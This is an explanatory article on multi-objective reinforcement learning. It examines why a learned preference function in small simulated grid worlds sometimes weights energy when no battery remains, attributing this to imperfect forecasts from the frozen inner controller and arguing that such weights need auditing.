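# How learned preference functions exploit unintended correlations, and why their preferences need auditing

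## What is a learned preference function?

A learned preference function is the part of an artificial agent that sets its priorities. The agent has several separately scored objectives, such as collecting things of value, keeping up its energy and staying out of danger. At every moment, the function takes the agent's situation as input and returns a preference, a set of weights that determines how much each objective counts in the next decision. In most systems with several objectives, a person supplies the weights. Here, a neural network learns them by trial and error, and its designers reward it only for one overall result, called the outer objective.

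The weights can mislead, even though each belongs to a named objective. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained such a function for an agent in a small simulated world with fruit to collect, batteries to recharge from and a danger zone. The outer objective was survival time. In some situations the trained agent gave top priority to energy although no battery remained for it to collect. Anyone reading the weights would have concluded that the agent was looking for energy. They report that the odd priority nevertheless helped the agent survive longer. To understand this, one has to know what a weight does inside the agent, starting with ordinary reinforcement learning.

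### Learning from a single score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step, the agent observes the state, which is the information it has about its situation, and takes one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The simpler of Liu and colleagues' two worlds is a grid of nine cells with one fruit tree and one battery box. Its state is a list of 19 numbers that covers the agent's position and energy, and the location and remaining contents of the tree and box. The six actions are four moves, collecting, and asking for help, which ends the episode (a single run from start to finish).

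A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and training searches for the policy that brings in the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts for about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100 instead of growing without limit. The discounted total is called the return, and the value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its policy.

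The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is more useful for choosing actions. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values does not need to plan ahead, because it can simply take the available action with the largest Q-value.

Q-learning is the classic method for estimating these numbers. After each step, the algorithm moves its old estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the new state. Each estimate therefore depends on other estimates, and a mistake about one state can spread to the states that lead to it. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table of values. The network returns a number for any state, including states that were rare in training, where the number may be little better than a guess.

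### Several scores and one set of weights

Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a list that has one entry per objective. Collecting a fruit might raise the achievement entry and lower the energy entry, because every action uses energy. The Q-value becomes a list too, with a separate forecast for each objective. Lists have no natural order, so the agent needs a way to turn each list into one number before it can pick the best action.

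The usual way is linear scalarization, which multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. With two objectives, the possible preferences form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and with three they form a triangle. For any number of objectives, the shape is called a simplex.

Suppose an agent has to choose between walking to the fruit tree and the battery box. The forecasts below are invented for illustration. In each preference, the first number is the weight on achievement and the second is the weight on energy.

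| Action | Achievement forecast | Energy forecast | Score under (0.8, 0.2) | Score under (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the fruit tree | 5 | −3 | 3.4 | −1.4 |
| Walk to the battery box | 1 | 6 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The agent goes for the fruit under the first preference and the battery under the second. It switches at an achievement weight of 9/13, or about 0.69. A small change in the weights near this point can change the agent's action, while a much larger change, such as from 0.70 to 1.00, has no effect here.

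A weight means little by itself because it multiplies a forecast. If the battery box is empty, the agent still has an energy forecast for every action, and a high energy weight still ranks the actions by those forecasts. The agent also cannot treat every goal as unimportant at the same time, because the weights must sum to 1 and lowering the energy weight always raises at least one other.

Linear weights also cannot select every Pareto-optimal outcome. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Strategies with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) are all Pareto-optimal, but no linear weights select the third. With weights that sum to 1, it always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan,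 2019) uses the term "convex coverage set" for the outcomes that at least one set of linear weights selects.

### One controller for every preference

An agent whose priorities may change needs a good policy for each preference it might receive, but training a separate policy for each one quickly becomes unmanageable. Yang and colleagues proposed Envelope Q-learning, which trains a single network for all preferences. The network takes the state s and the preference w as input and returns a list of forecasts, Q(s, a, w), for each action a. In one of their examples, a virtual assistant's users may want either short or thorough answers. The same network serves both groups, using different preference weights w.

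During training the algorithm draws preferences at random. It can also reuse one recorded step under many different preferences, because what the environment did in response to an action does not depend on the weights. The main novelty lies in the target. An ordinary update for preference w looks at the next state and asks which action has the best forecast under w. The envelope update searches over the next actions and over all other preferences w′ as well, and keeps the list of forecasts that scores highest when w does the weighing:

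target = r + γ Q(s′, a′, w′), with a′ and w′ chosen to maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′)

Here r is the list of rewards, s′ is the next state, and the dot is the multiply-and-add operation from the worked example. This update lets the agent reuse what it discovers under one preference when it follows another. If the agent happened to find a good energy-saving route while training under an achievement-heavy preference, it can use that route immediately under an energy-heavy one. With an ordinary update, it would have to find the route again.

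Yang and colleagues prove that repeating this update makes the forecasts converge to optimal ones, which yield the best possible score under every preference. The proof applies to exact updates for every combination of state, action and preference. A neural network that learns from samples only approximates this, and it will probably do better on combinations that appeared often in training. Coverage, meaning how well training included a given state together with a given preference, varies across the network's inputs.

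Q(s, a, w) forecasts what will happen if the agent takes action a and then keeps preference w for the rest of the episode. The network therefore doesn't forecast outcomes for an agent whose weights change during the episode, such as one that favours energy now and achievement three steps later.

### The two-level agent

Envelope Q-learning does not specify where the preference comes from. In Yang and colleagues' work, either a user states the preference or the agent infers a single hidden one from a few trials of a new task. Liu and colleagues add an upper level that produces a new preference at every step. They build the agent in two stages.

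The first stage trains a controller with Envelope Q-learning on the separate objectives and then freezes it. This inner controller supplies the repertoire, the set of behaviours the agent can produce across all possible preferences.

In the second stage they train the preference function, which they write as e. It is a network with four hidden layers. Its last operation, the softmax, turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. One step of the finished agent then runs as follows:

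1. The agent observes the state s.
2. The preference function returns the weights w = e(s).
3. The inner controller computes w · Q(s, a, w) for each of the six actions and takes the action with the highest score.
4. The environment moves to the next state, and the cycle starts again.

The preference function takes only the current state as input. It keeps no record of earlier states or weights, so a priority lasts for several steps only when successive states happen to produce similar weights.

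In the second stage, the reward is 1 for each step the agent survives and 0 when the episode ends. The upper level gets no direct reward for fruit or batteries, so they matter only insofar as pursuing them helps the agent survive.

The preference function has no examples of correct weights to learn from, so Liu and colleagues use an actor-critic method, in which two networks learn together. The actor is the preference function. The critic estimates how much discounted survival will follow if the agent adopts weights w in state s. Much as in Q-learning, the critic's training target is the reward just received plus 0.99 times its own estimate for the next state, or the reward alone if the episode has ended. The actor then shifts w in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. If the estimate rises with the energy weight in a certain state, the actor increases that weight there, whatever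 the reason for the rise. Training ran for 20,000 rounds in the nine-cell world and 160,000 in the larger one with the danger zone.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge an awkward feature of this construction. The inner controller picks one discrete action, so the true effect of the weights on survival is a step function, flat over wide ranges with jumps where the action changes. The actor needs a gradient to follow, and it gets one from the critic, which approximates the step function smoothly. The method worked well enough in these experiments, but they leave a comparison with other optimizers to later work.

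This division of labour affects how the weights can be read in two ways. First, the upper level can only choose actions that some preference in the repertoire would produce. In a state where every preference leads to the same action, its choice of weights has no effect on behaviour. Second, the weights take their names from the first stage, in which the energy weight multiplied energy rewards, so a high energy weight is intended to mean seeking energy. In the second stage, the repertoire is fixed and the upper level's only feedback is survival time, so it is neither rewarded for keeping to that meaning nor penalised for departing from it.

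Liu and colleagues call the upper level's output an "emotional preference", after a psychological theory in which emotions regulate which goals take priority. They say they are not claiming that the agent feels anything.

### Other agents that learn their own weights

Other systems also learn the weights, though the details differ in ways that affect how far the result can be trusted. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) applies the idea to teams of two or three simulated agents that must, for example, spread out over a set of landmarks while using little energy. A user sets a team preference, which is the trade-off wanted from the group as a whole. In the dynamic version of the method, a network called a preference controller also gives each agent an individual preference at every timestep, based on what that agent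 has observed so far.

The individual preference is an input to the agent's policy and sets how much each objective counts when the policy learns from experience. After the policies have changed under the current individual preferences, the algorithm collects new data and scores them by the team preference. It then adjusts the preference controller in the direction that would have made the change more useful to the team. Policies and preferences therefore develop together, whereas the lower level of Liu and colleagues' agent is frozen. The outer objective also covers more than survival, since it is a weighted sum of the same objectives that the individual preferences weigh.

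In example episodes, the individual weights varied between agents and over time, while the team preference stayed fixed at 0.35 for the task and 0.65 for energy. Xia and Herrmann note that their tasks do not separate roles or tendencies clearly enough to link a change in the weights to a particular change in behaviour.

In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) treat the right weights as hidden, so the agent must infer them. A network uses the last few states (three in their experiments) to form a probability distribution over possible preferences. The agent draws several candidates from this distribution, predicts each one's score under that candidate's own weights, and adopts the one with the highest score. The researchers train the network jointly with a policy that takes the chosen preference as input. In one test, the agent stands in a queue for food and can wait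 or cut in, which sets energy against morality. In another, it crosses a maze in which deadlines, hazards and energy costs change without warning.

Liu and colleagues object that this method does not clearly define which goal guides the weights. The objection has some force, because each candidate preference is scored using its own weights and can score highest simply by favouring whichever objective currently gives the highest return. Cao and colleagues warn that maximising the weighted return alone could make the weights swing wildly or exploit passing fluctuations, and they add training terms to prevent this.

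One of these terms, which bears directly on the puzzle of the missing battery, compares the direction of the weights with the direction of the estimated returns and penalises a mismatch. If the estimated return is currently 5 for achievement and 0 for energy, a preference of (1, 0) incurs no penalty and a preference of (0, 1) incurs a penalty of 1. The stated purpose is to discourage preferences for objectives that the agent cannot currently attain. Liu and colleagues' training has no such term. Other parts of the training objective can outweigh the penalty, and it relies on the estimated returns being roughly right. Still, it shows that designers can build in a link between a weight and what is attainable, and that they should not expect the link to appear by itself.

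### Preferences of the agent and preferences of people

In machine learning, the word "preference" more commonly refers to people's judgements. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a person sees two examples of behaviour and says which is better. From many such comparisons, an algorithm estimates a reward function, often called a reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to score well on it. Developers use this approach for robots and large language models.

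The Bradley–Terry model is usually used to relate people's judgements to rewards. In this model, the probability that a person picks the first example depends on the difference between the two examples' scores. The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal, about 73 percent if the first example scores 1 point higher, and about 95 percent if it scores 3 points higher. The algorithm looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

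Learning preferences is also difficult when there are several objectives. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that a single comparison can combine quite different reasons into one verdict, so a model may learn what pleases people on average and fail where objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues let the person answer that two examples are incomparable, for instance when one car drives faster and the other more safely, and use the answers to estimate a separate score for each objective.

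A reward model learns from human judgements to score behaviour, whereas a preference function uses the agent's state to set weights on its objectives. In Liu and colleagues' agent, the preference function learns these weights from survival alone. People choose that agent's objectives and make survival the measure of success, but nobody specifies how much energy should matter in a particular state. If a reward model gives a strange score, an investigator can show people the same two examples and see whether they agree with it. If a preference function gives energy a strange weight, the training record contains no human answer to compare it with, only states, weights, actions and whether the agent survived the next step.

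## What did the battery experiments find?

Liu and colleagues tested their learned preference function in two small grid worlds. It kept the agent alive longer than any fixed preference they tried and the two switching rules they wrote by hand. A controller trained directly on survival kept the agent alive even longer. How impressive these results are depends on the rules of the worlds, which in the simpler one determine how long any agent can last.

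### The rules of the two worlds

The basic world is a three-by-three grid. At the start of each episode, the simulator puts a fruit tree and a battery box in two different cells and the agent in a random cell. The tree carries one to four fruits, and the box holds one to three batteries. The agent can see where both are and how many items each still holds.

The agent starts with 6 points of energy. Every action uses 1 point and lowers the energy reward by 1. Collecting a fruit earns 5 points of achievement. Collecting a battery refills the agent's energy to its maximum, minus the point used by the action, so an agent with 1 point left ends up with 5. The energy reward for a battery is twice the energy gained, or 8 in this case. If energy reaches zero, the agent loses 10 points of achievement and the episode ends.

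Asking for help also ends the episode, after using the usual amount of energy. No help arrives in the simulation, so the action is only a way to stop without incurring the penalty for running out of energy.

The advanced world is a four-by-four grid with two fruit trees and one battery box. The agent starts with 9 points of energy. Fruit, batteries and asking for help work as before, but an agent that runs out of energy now loses 10 points of safety as well as 10 of achievement.

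This world also has a danger zone. The simulator picks a centre cell that does not contain the agent, a tree or the battery box, and the zone consists of that cell and its neighbours, including the diagonal ones. It covers up to nine of the sixteen cells. Entering the centre lowers safety by 10 points and ends the episode. Entering any other cell in the zone lowers safety by 1 point and ends the episode with probability one half. The battery box can be in one of these outer cells, so the agent may have to risk ending the episode to recharge. The agent's input always includes the zone's location.

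Liu and colleagues count roughly 70,000 possible states in the basic world and 260 million in the advanced one.

### The agents used for comparison

The simplest baselines hold one preference for the whole episode. In the basic world, Liu and colleagues tested eleven of these, from all weight on achievement to all weight on energy in steps of 0.1. In the advanced world, they tested 21 weightings of achievement, energy and safety, in steps of 0.2.

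They also wrote two rules that switch the preference according to the state. In the basic world, the energy rule gives energy a weight of 0.9 when the agent has 3 energy points or fewer, and otherwise gives achievement a weight of 0.9. The battery rule puts all the weight on energy while the box still holds a battery, and all of it on achievement afterwards. In the advanced world, both rules switch at the same points, but between an energy weight of 0.90 and an achievement weight of 0.85, with the safety weight fixed at 0.05.

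The last baseline has no preferences. It is a separate controller that chooses actions directly and learns only from the survival reward, so it is not limited to what the frozen inner controller can do.

### How long the agents survived

The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Agent | Basic world | Advanced world |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preference function | 14.97 ± 4.18 | 14.81 ± 9.56 |
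| Battery rule | 14.53 ± 4.11 | 14.39 ± 9.44 |
| Energy rule | 11.81 ± 5.21 | 13.62 ± 8.86 |
| Best fixed preference | 12.88 ± 4.34 | 14.24 ± 9.15 |
| Direct survival controller | 16.00 ± 4.08 | 16.26 ± 9.04 |

The best fixed preference was an even split in the basic world and all weight on energy in the advanced one.

The longest possible life in the basic world can be calculated from the rules. The agent should wait until it has 1 point of energy left before taking each battery, because a battery taken earlier restores less. It then takes its first battery on step 6 and each further one 5 steps later. The last battery leaves it with 5 points, enough for 5 more steps, so it can live for 11 steps with one battery, 16 with two and 21 with three. If the three box sizes are equally likely, the average is 16.00 and the standard deviation 4.08, the same as the direct survival controller's results.

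The direct controller appears to have solved the basic world, and the learned preference function falls about one step short of the maximum. The spread comes from some boxes holding more batteries than others, which would give even a perfect agent a standard deviation of 4.08.

A similar calculation explains why a constant priority on energy does poorly. Each step of waiting loses 1 point of energy reward but makes the next battery worth 2 points more, so an energy-seeking agent also has reason to wait. Once the box is empty, every further step only loses reward, so the agent does best to ask for help immediately. It then lives for 7, 12 or 17 steps, 12 on average. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 11.98 steps for the agent whose preference puts all its weight on energy, and it asked for help in practically every episode. It misses the last four steps of the maximum lifespan.

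The advanced world has no such simple benchmark. Without the danger zone, an agent that timed its collecting well would last about 25 steps on average, compared with 16.26 for the direct survival controller. Deaths in the zone and batteries too risky to reach must explain some of the difference, but the controller may also have learned imperfectly, so its score, the best that Liu and colleagues obtained, may not be the best possible.

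The battery rule is the most demanding comparison for the learned function because the rule also adapts to the situation. The learned function outperforms the rule by 0.44 steps in the basic world and 0.42 in the advanced one, which closes about 30 percent and 22 percent, respectively, of the gap between the rule and the direct controller.

The learned function beat two fairly crude rules. In the advanced world, neither rule ever gives safety more than 5 percent of the weight, while the learned function often gives it nearly all of the weight once the batteries have run out. Liu and colleagues did not test a handwritten rule that does the same, which would have been an obvious comparison. Their results therefore leave open whether a person could easily have written down what the function found.

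### Variation between trained agents

The standard deviations in the table measure how much episodes differ. They do not show how much retraining the preference function from a different random starting point would change the result.

Liu and colleagues ran 200,000 evaluation episodes in the basic world, enough to estimate each average to within about 0.01 of a step. The 0.44-step lead in that world therefore cannot be an accident of a small sample, a common source of error. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on training language models with reinforcement learning, mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

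The result in the advanced world is less clear because the survival table doesn't give the number of episodes. Liu and colleagues used 20,000 episodes to plot the rewards of fixed preferences in that world. If they used as many to measure survival, the lead of 0.42 steps is a little over four times its standard error and is unlikely to be luck. If they used only a few hundred, the lead could easily be luck.

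Running more episodes cannot answer the question about retraining. Liu and colleagues show training curves for five runs in each world, and survival rises and then levels off in both. They do not list the final survival time of each run, or say whether the table describes one trained agent or all five. They also report no results with a second inner controller, which might have different strengths and weaknesses for the preference function to exploit.

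Research on other tasks suggests that five runs may be too few for a difference this small. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained several algorithms 20 times each on eight simulated robot tasks. With two runs, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 90 percent above and below the average score. The margin fell to about 40 percent with three runs and 22 percent with five. With ten runs, it was about 5 percent on the easiest tasks but still 30 percent on the hardest.

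The lead over the battery rule in the basic world is only 3 percent of the learned function's average. The percentages from simulated robots do not apply directly here, because runs probably have less room to differ in a nine-cell grid with a hard upper limit on survival. The battery rule also needs no training of its own once the inner controller exists, which removes one source of variation. Still, the lead is small enough that the individual runs' results matter.

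Agreement among a few runs can mislead too. On two of their tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found a wider interval with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to give similar scores. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, recommends at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment before trusting the usual bootstrapped confidence intervals. Few research groups do that many, but worlds as small as these take little compute to simulate, so many more than five runs should be feasible.

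Liu and colleagues say that the large standard deviations in the advanced world reflect random deaths in the danger zone rather than unstable preference learning. That reading is reasonable, but the numbers aren't evidence of stable learning either. Independent work could help, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no replication, published reply or public code for these experiments. Liu and colleagues themselves complain that missing code makes Cao and colleagues' method hard to replicate.

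### Fruit and calls for help

The learned function and the direct survival controller both learn only from survival, but the learned function's agent collected far more fruit. It averaged 1.37 fruits per episode in the basic world and 0.76 in the advanced world, compared with 0.09 and 0.03 for the direct controller's agent. Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage because the agent keeps pursuing several objectives while it survives.

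The training curves suggest a less flattering interpretation, that fruit was mostly a by-product of the behaviours in the repertoire. Fruit collection fell in both worlds as survival improved. In the advanced world, the battery rule also collected more fruit, 1.12 per episode, and survived almost as long. Someone who wanted both fruit and survival might well prefer the rule.

In the basic world, the two agents have nearly the same average battery count, at 2.11 for the learned function and 2.12 for the direct controller. Both are slightly above 2.00, the average the box would hold if its three sizes were equally likely. This may be because the counter also records attempts to collect from an empty box.

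In the basic world, every fixed preference ended practically every episode with a call for help. The learned function did so in 64 percent of episodes and the direct controller in only 3 percent, so the direct controller ran out of energy almost every time. Running out costs 10 points of achievement, but the survival reward is the same whether the agent stops safely on its last point of energy or runs out. A designer who cared about how an episode ends would have to include it in the outer objective.

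### The dispute over the danger zone

As it trained in the advanced world, the agent spent more time in the danger zone. Liu and colleagues argue that this is not a direct failure of safety regulation, because batteries can lie inside the zone and the energy may be worth the risk. The averages for five agents help to test this argument. The fixed preferences list the weights for achievement, energy and safety, in that order.

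| Agent | Steps survived | Batteries | Steps in the zone | Episodes ending in a call for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preference function | 14.81 | 1.14 | 0.61 | 59% |
| Battery rule | 14.39 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 64% |
| Fixed (0, 1, 0) | 14.24 | 1.20 | 0.77 | 53% |
| Fixed (0, 0.2, 0.8) | 12.29 | 1.08 | 0.25 | 90% |
| Direct survival controller | 16.26 | 1.18 | 0.44 | 64% |

The direct survival controller's results are hard to reconcile with their defence. It collected slightly more batteries than the learned function's agent and lived about a step and a half longer, while spending 28 percent fewer steps in the zone, so the extra exposure was not necessary for survival in this world. The extra exposure is also substantial. If each step in the zone carries a 50 percent chance of death, 17 extra steps per 100 episodes mean eight or nine extra deaths.

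Liu and colleagues could reply that the direct controller can choose any action, while the preference function is limited to what the frozen inner controller can do. Among the agents that use that inner controller, the one with the learned function lived longest, and the two that came closest spent more time in the zone. Taking the risk may therefore have been the best choice available with that controller.

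But batteries alone do not seem to explain why the learned function's agent accepts so much more danger. An agent with the same inner controller and a fixed safety weight of 0.8 collected 1.08 batteries per episode, only 0.06 fewer, with less than half as many steps in the zone. It survived for less time, but that probably has more to do with how often it asked for help than with batteries.

A breakdown of the steps in the zone would settle the matter, but Liu and colleagues report only the total. An agent that enters at low energy to reach a battery is making the trade they describe, but their argument does not cover the risk an agent takes when it enters while the box is empty or stands elsewhere in the zone.

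### Which preferences appeared where

Liu and colleagues recorded the function's output during evaluation to see what it had learned, and assigned each preference to the nearest point on a grid of reference preferences. In the basic world, they did this for 15,009 states across 1,000 episodes. More than half of the preferences were closest to full priority on energy, about 18 percent to full priority on achievement, and the rest to points in between.

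Of the 2,760 states where achievement came first, 2,576 (93.3 percent) had no battery left to recharge from. This pattern is sensible, and anyone reading the weights would expect it.

The percentage does not measure how often the function chose achievement once the batteries were gone, but the rules imply a lower bound. After taking the last battery, the agent has at most five more decisions to make, so 1,000 episodes can contain at most 5,000 states without a battery. Achievement therefore dominated in at least 52 percent of these states. The results do not include the preferences in the rest, which could be as many as 2,400 states.

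In one typical episode, the agent gave energy almost all the weight for about five steps, moved to weights of roughly (0.27, 0.73) just before collecting a battery, and then switched to achievement and went for fruit. It returned to energy when its reserves ran low. Across all episodes, stretches of full energy priority lasted 3.0 steps on average and stretches of full achievement priority lasted 2.5, while most intermediate preferences lasted little more than one step.

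For the advanced world, the analysis covers only 100 episodes and 1,478 states. Energy dominated in 568 states (38.4 percent), safety in 367 (24.8 percent) and achievement in 186 (12.6 percent). Safety's large share is surprising because an agent that gave safety full priority throughout an episode lived for only 9.40 steps, the worst result of all 21 fixed preferences. Evidently, a preference can be useful for part of an episode even if it works badly when held throughout.

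No battery remained in 264 (72 percent) of the 367 safety-dominant states. This too makes intuitive sense, because an agent that can no longer recharge has less reason to enter the danger zone.

The energy-dominant states include the puzzling cases in which no battery remained. Liu and colleagues call these cases occasional but do not report how many of the 568 states were affected or whether such cases occurred in all five training runs.

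## Why would an agent favour energy when no battery is left?

The agent can't save its remaining energy by favouring it, because every action uses 1 point. Once the box is empty, the only way to lose less energy is to ask for help, which ends the episode. A high energy weight should therefore shorten the agent's life, and a preference function that learns only from survival should learn to avoid it.

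Liu and colleagues suggest that the inner controller had too little practice in states with no battery left, so a high energy weight doesn't have the effect there that its name implies. It is also possible that several actions tie, or that the weight has no effect at all. The rules of the basic world show what each explanation has to account for.

### What accurate forecasts would recommend

With b batteries in the box, the longest possible life in the basic world is 5b + 6 steps, and the last battery comes on step 5b + 1. An agent with all its weight on energy should follow the same schedule up to that battery and then ask for help.

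Under the energy rewards, the agent gains 4 points by stopping when no battery is left. It loses 5 points on the way to the first battery and then gains 8. It loses 4 points waiting for each later battery and again gains 8. By the time the box is empty, the agent has 4b − 1 points and can only lose points from then on. It finishes with 4b − 2 points after 5b + 2 steps if it asks for help at once, but with 4b − 6 points after 5b + 6 steps if it carries on until its energy runs out.

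Asking for help is better by 4 points. The measured average of 11.98 steps is within 0.02 of what this schedule gives, so the inner controller has evidently learned to act almost perfectly in the situations that full energy priority normally leads to.

The next table extends the calculation to later states. It shows what accurate forecasts would be for an agent with an empty box and no fruit within reach, assuming the controller discounts later rewards only slightly.

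| Energy left | Action | Achievement forecast | Energy forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Ask for help | 0 | −1 |
| 2 or more | Do anything else, then ask for help | 0 | about −2 |
| 1 | Ask for help | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | Do anything else | −10 | −1 |

When the agent has 2 or more points of energy left, the energy forecasts favour asking for help by about 1 point, and the achievement forecasts tie. When it has only 1 point left, the energy forecasts tie, and the achievement forecasts strongly favour asking for help.

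The agent lives equally long whatever it does, as long as it doesn't ask for help before its last point of energy and, in the advanced world, doesn't die in the danger zone. With accurate forecasts, full priority on achievement would therefore be the best choice once the box is empty, because any weight on energy favours stopping. If the preference function chooses energy instead, either the forecasts are wrong or the choice doesn't affect survival.

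### Too little practice near the end

Liu and colleagues' explanation concerns the advanced world. The energy-heavy policy asks for help after collecting the available batteries and therefore "has limited coverage of some low-energy states", they write. The preference function can select that policy in such states "without inheriting the same terminal behavior" and so extend survival. They say that this is part of the reason for the odd preferences and do not name the rest. They also show no forecasts from the states in question, so the details of the mechanism have to be inferred. It would probably work like this:

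1. While the inner controller is training, an agent with full energy priority asks for help soon after the last battery. It rarely experiences low energy with an empty box.
2. The network still produces forecasts for those states, but they are less reliable. The correct margin in favour of help is only about 1 point, and the same network has to fit 5-point fruits, 8-point batteries and 10-point penalties. A modest error is enough to put another action ahead.
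3. In the second stage of training, a different preference carries the agent into one of these states.
4. The preference function tries a high energy weight there. Because of the error, the agent moves instead of asking for help, and it survives longer. The critic's estimate for that weight rises, and the actor increases the weight.

The agent has a considerable incentive to carry on in the last step. With 3 points of energy left, it gets a survival return of 0 if it asks for help and 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 if it carries on to the end. It gets the same survival reward whether the forecast that keeps it moving is sound or faulty.

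Liu and colleagues' results for the basic world give some support to this account, although they do not use them that way. Until the last battery is taken, the battery rule's agent behaves exactly like the one with constant energy priority, which takes that battery on step 10.98 on average and asks for help one step later. The battery rule then switches to full achievement priority, and its agent lives for 14.53 steps. It therefore keeps going for about three and a half of the five steps that remain, so changing the preference does carry the agent beyond the point where the energy policy stops.

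The energy rule provides better evidence. It switches from a preference of (0.9, 0.1) to one of (0.1, 0.9) when energy falls to 3 points. When Liu and colleagues held either preference fixed, almost every episode ended with a call for help. Under the rule, 10 percent of episodes ended without a call, which in the basic world means the agent ran out of energy.

Ties can't explain this, because even with an achievement weight of only 0.1, asking for help on the last point of energy should score a full point higher, or half a point higher if the agent could collect one more fruit as it runs out. The forecasts must have been wrong by at least that much. A handwritten rule was enough to produce these errors, which affected the outcome only when the agent changed preference partway through an episode.

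However, the failures may have occurred while batteries were still in the box. The rule's agent collected only 1.61 batteries on average, so in many episodes a battery probably remained, perhaps too far away to reach. The failures are evidence of poor forecasts at low energy in general.

The learned function's lead over the battery rule also suggests that the forecasts contain errors. No agent can take its last battery later than step 11 on average, and the battery rule's agent already takes it on step 10.98. Nearly all of the 0.44-step lead must therefore arise after the last battery, when the rule always gives achievement full priority and the learned function often doesn't. With accurate forecasts, moving weight from achievement to energy could only make the agent call for help earlier.

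We can't tell from the lead whether full energy priority or some mixed preference delays the call. The delay could also have an innocent cause, since the learned function's earlier choices may leave more fruit on the tree and so give an achievement-seeking agent something to do for longer.

### Experience shared between preferences

The account so far assumes that the controller learns about energy priority only from episodes in which energy has priority. Many methods work that way. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) point out in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms that learn from stored experience use data collected under one preference to train only that preference.

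Envelope Q-learning, which Liu and colleagues use for their inner controller, is different because it reuses each recorded step under many preferences. If an episode that favours achievements heavily brings the agent to 2 points of energy with an empty box, that step can also improve the forecasts used when energy has full priority.

Stopping early therefore doesn't by itself leave the energy policy's forecasts untrained, but sharing experience between preferences cannot add a state that no training episode reached. In Yang and colleagues' algorithm, the agent follows one preference throughout each training episode, apart from occasional random actions, whereas the finished agent can change its preference at every step. An agent that seeks energy until the box is empty and then turns to fruit will often have little energy, no batteries and plenty of fruit left. In training, an agent that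 puts achievement first tends to collect the fruit and leave batteries behind, averaging 1.99 fruits and 1.43 batteries, while one that puts energy first stops before its energy runs low. Mixed preferences and random actions will produce some of the missing combinations of energy, batteries and fruit, but probably not all.

The network may also get little training on extreme preferences. If the algorithm drew preferences uniformly, energy would have a weight of at least 0.95 in 5 percent of draws with two objectives, but in only 0.25 percent with three, because the other two weights would both have to be small. The odd preferences that Liu and colleagues discuss are in this rarely sampled range of the advanced world. The network can generalise from nearby preferences, so its forecasts there may still be accurate, but they have had less direct correction during training.

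Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) warned in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that experience gathered by the best policy for one set of weights can harm training for another. A store of limited size may also discard early exploration before the agent is given weights for which it would be useful. To reduce this unevenness, they added a second store that accepts a new episode only if it makes the collection more diverse.

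*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) measures how much damage pairing experience with preferences poorly can do. It studies a shortcut that replaces the preference an agent was following with the trade-off the agent happened to achieve. For example, if a simulated hopping robot shuffles forward briefly and falls over, the shortcut treats that shuffle as what the preference called for. Over many short episodes, this concentrates training on a narrow range of preferences.

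The shortcut made performance worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and better in only one. A blend of one quarter achieved trade-off and three quarters original preference restored performance to its previous level in 16 of those 19. The blend also cut the share of preferences for which the agent did clearly worse than without relabelling, from 69 percent to 6 percent.

Envelope Q-learning draws its replacement preferences at random, so it should avoid this collapse. Bonin and colleagues show that poor coverage can ruin a controller across much of the preference range, which makes Liu and colleagues' explanation more plausible. But they measured coverage of preferences over whole episodes, and the battery puzzle depends on how well training covered particular states.

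### Ties on the last point of energy

With 1 point of energy left and no battery to collect, every action reduces the energy reward by 1 point and ends the episode. The energy forecasts should therefore be the same for all six actions. Survival is also the same, so the preference function's choice of weight doesn't affect the outer objective. Only the achievement forecasts differ between actions, because of the 10-point penalty for running out of energy.

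If the function happens to give energy nearly all the weight, that penalty has little effect. An achievement weight of 0.05 still puts help ahead by 0.5 points, but a weight of 0.001 puts it ahead by only 0.01. Tiny errors in the energy forecasts can then change what the agent does.

This explanation predicts that the agent will call for help less often but won't live longer. The agent did call less often, in 64 percent of episodes under the learned function compared with practically every episode under the fixed preferences. In the basic world, an episode without a call always ends with the agent doing something else on its last point of energy. Had it asked for help at that moment, it would have lived exactly as long. The help rate therefore doesn't show whether the agent also avoided asking earlier, when not asking would have added steps.

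The direct survival controller's agent asked for help in only 3 percent of episodes, although it too had nothing to gain by refusing help on its last point of energy. It had probably learned to avoid help at higher energy levels, where asking does shorten its life, and carried the habit over to the last point. The preference function may carry over its weights in the same way.

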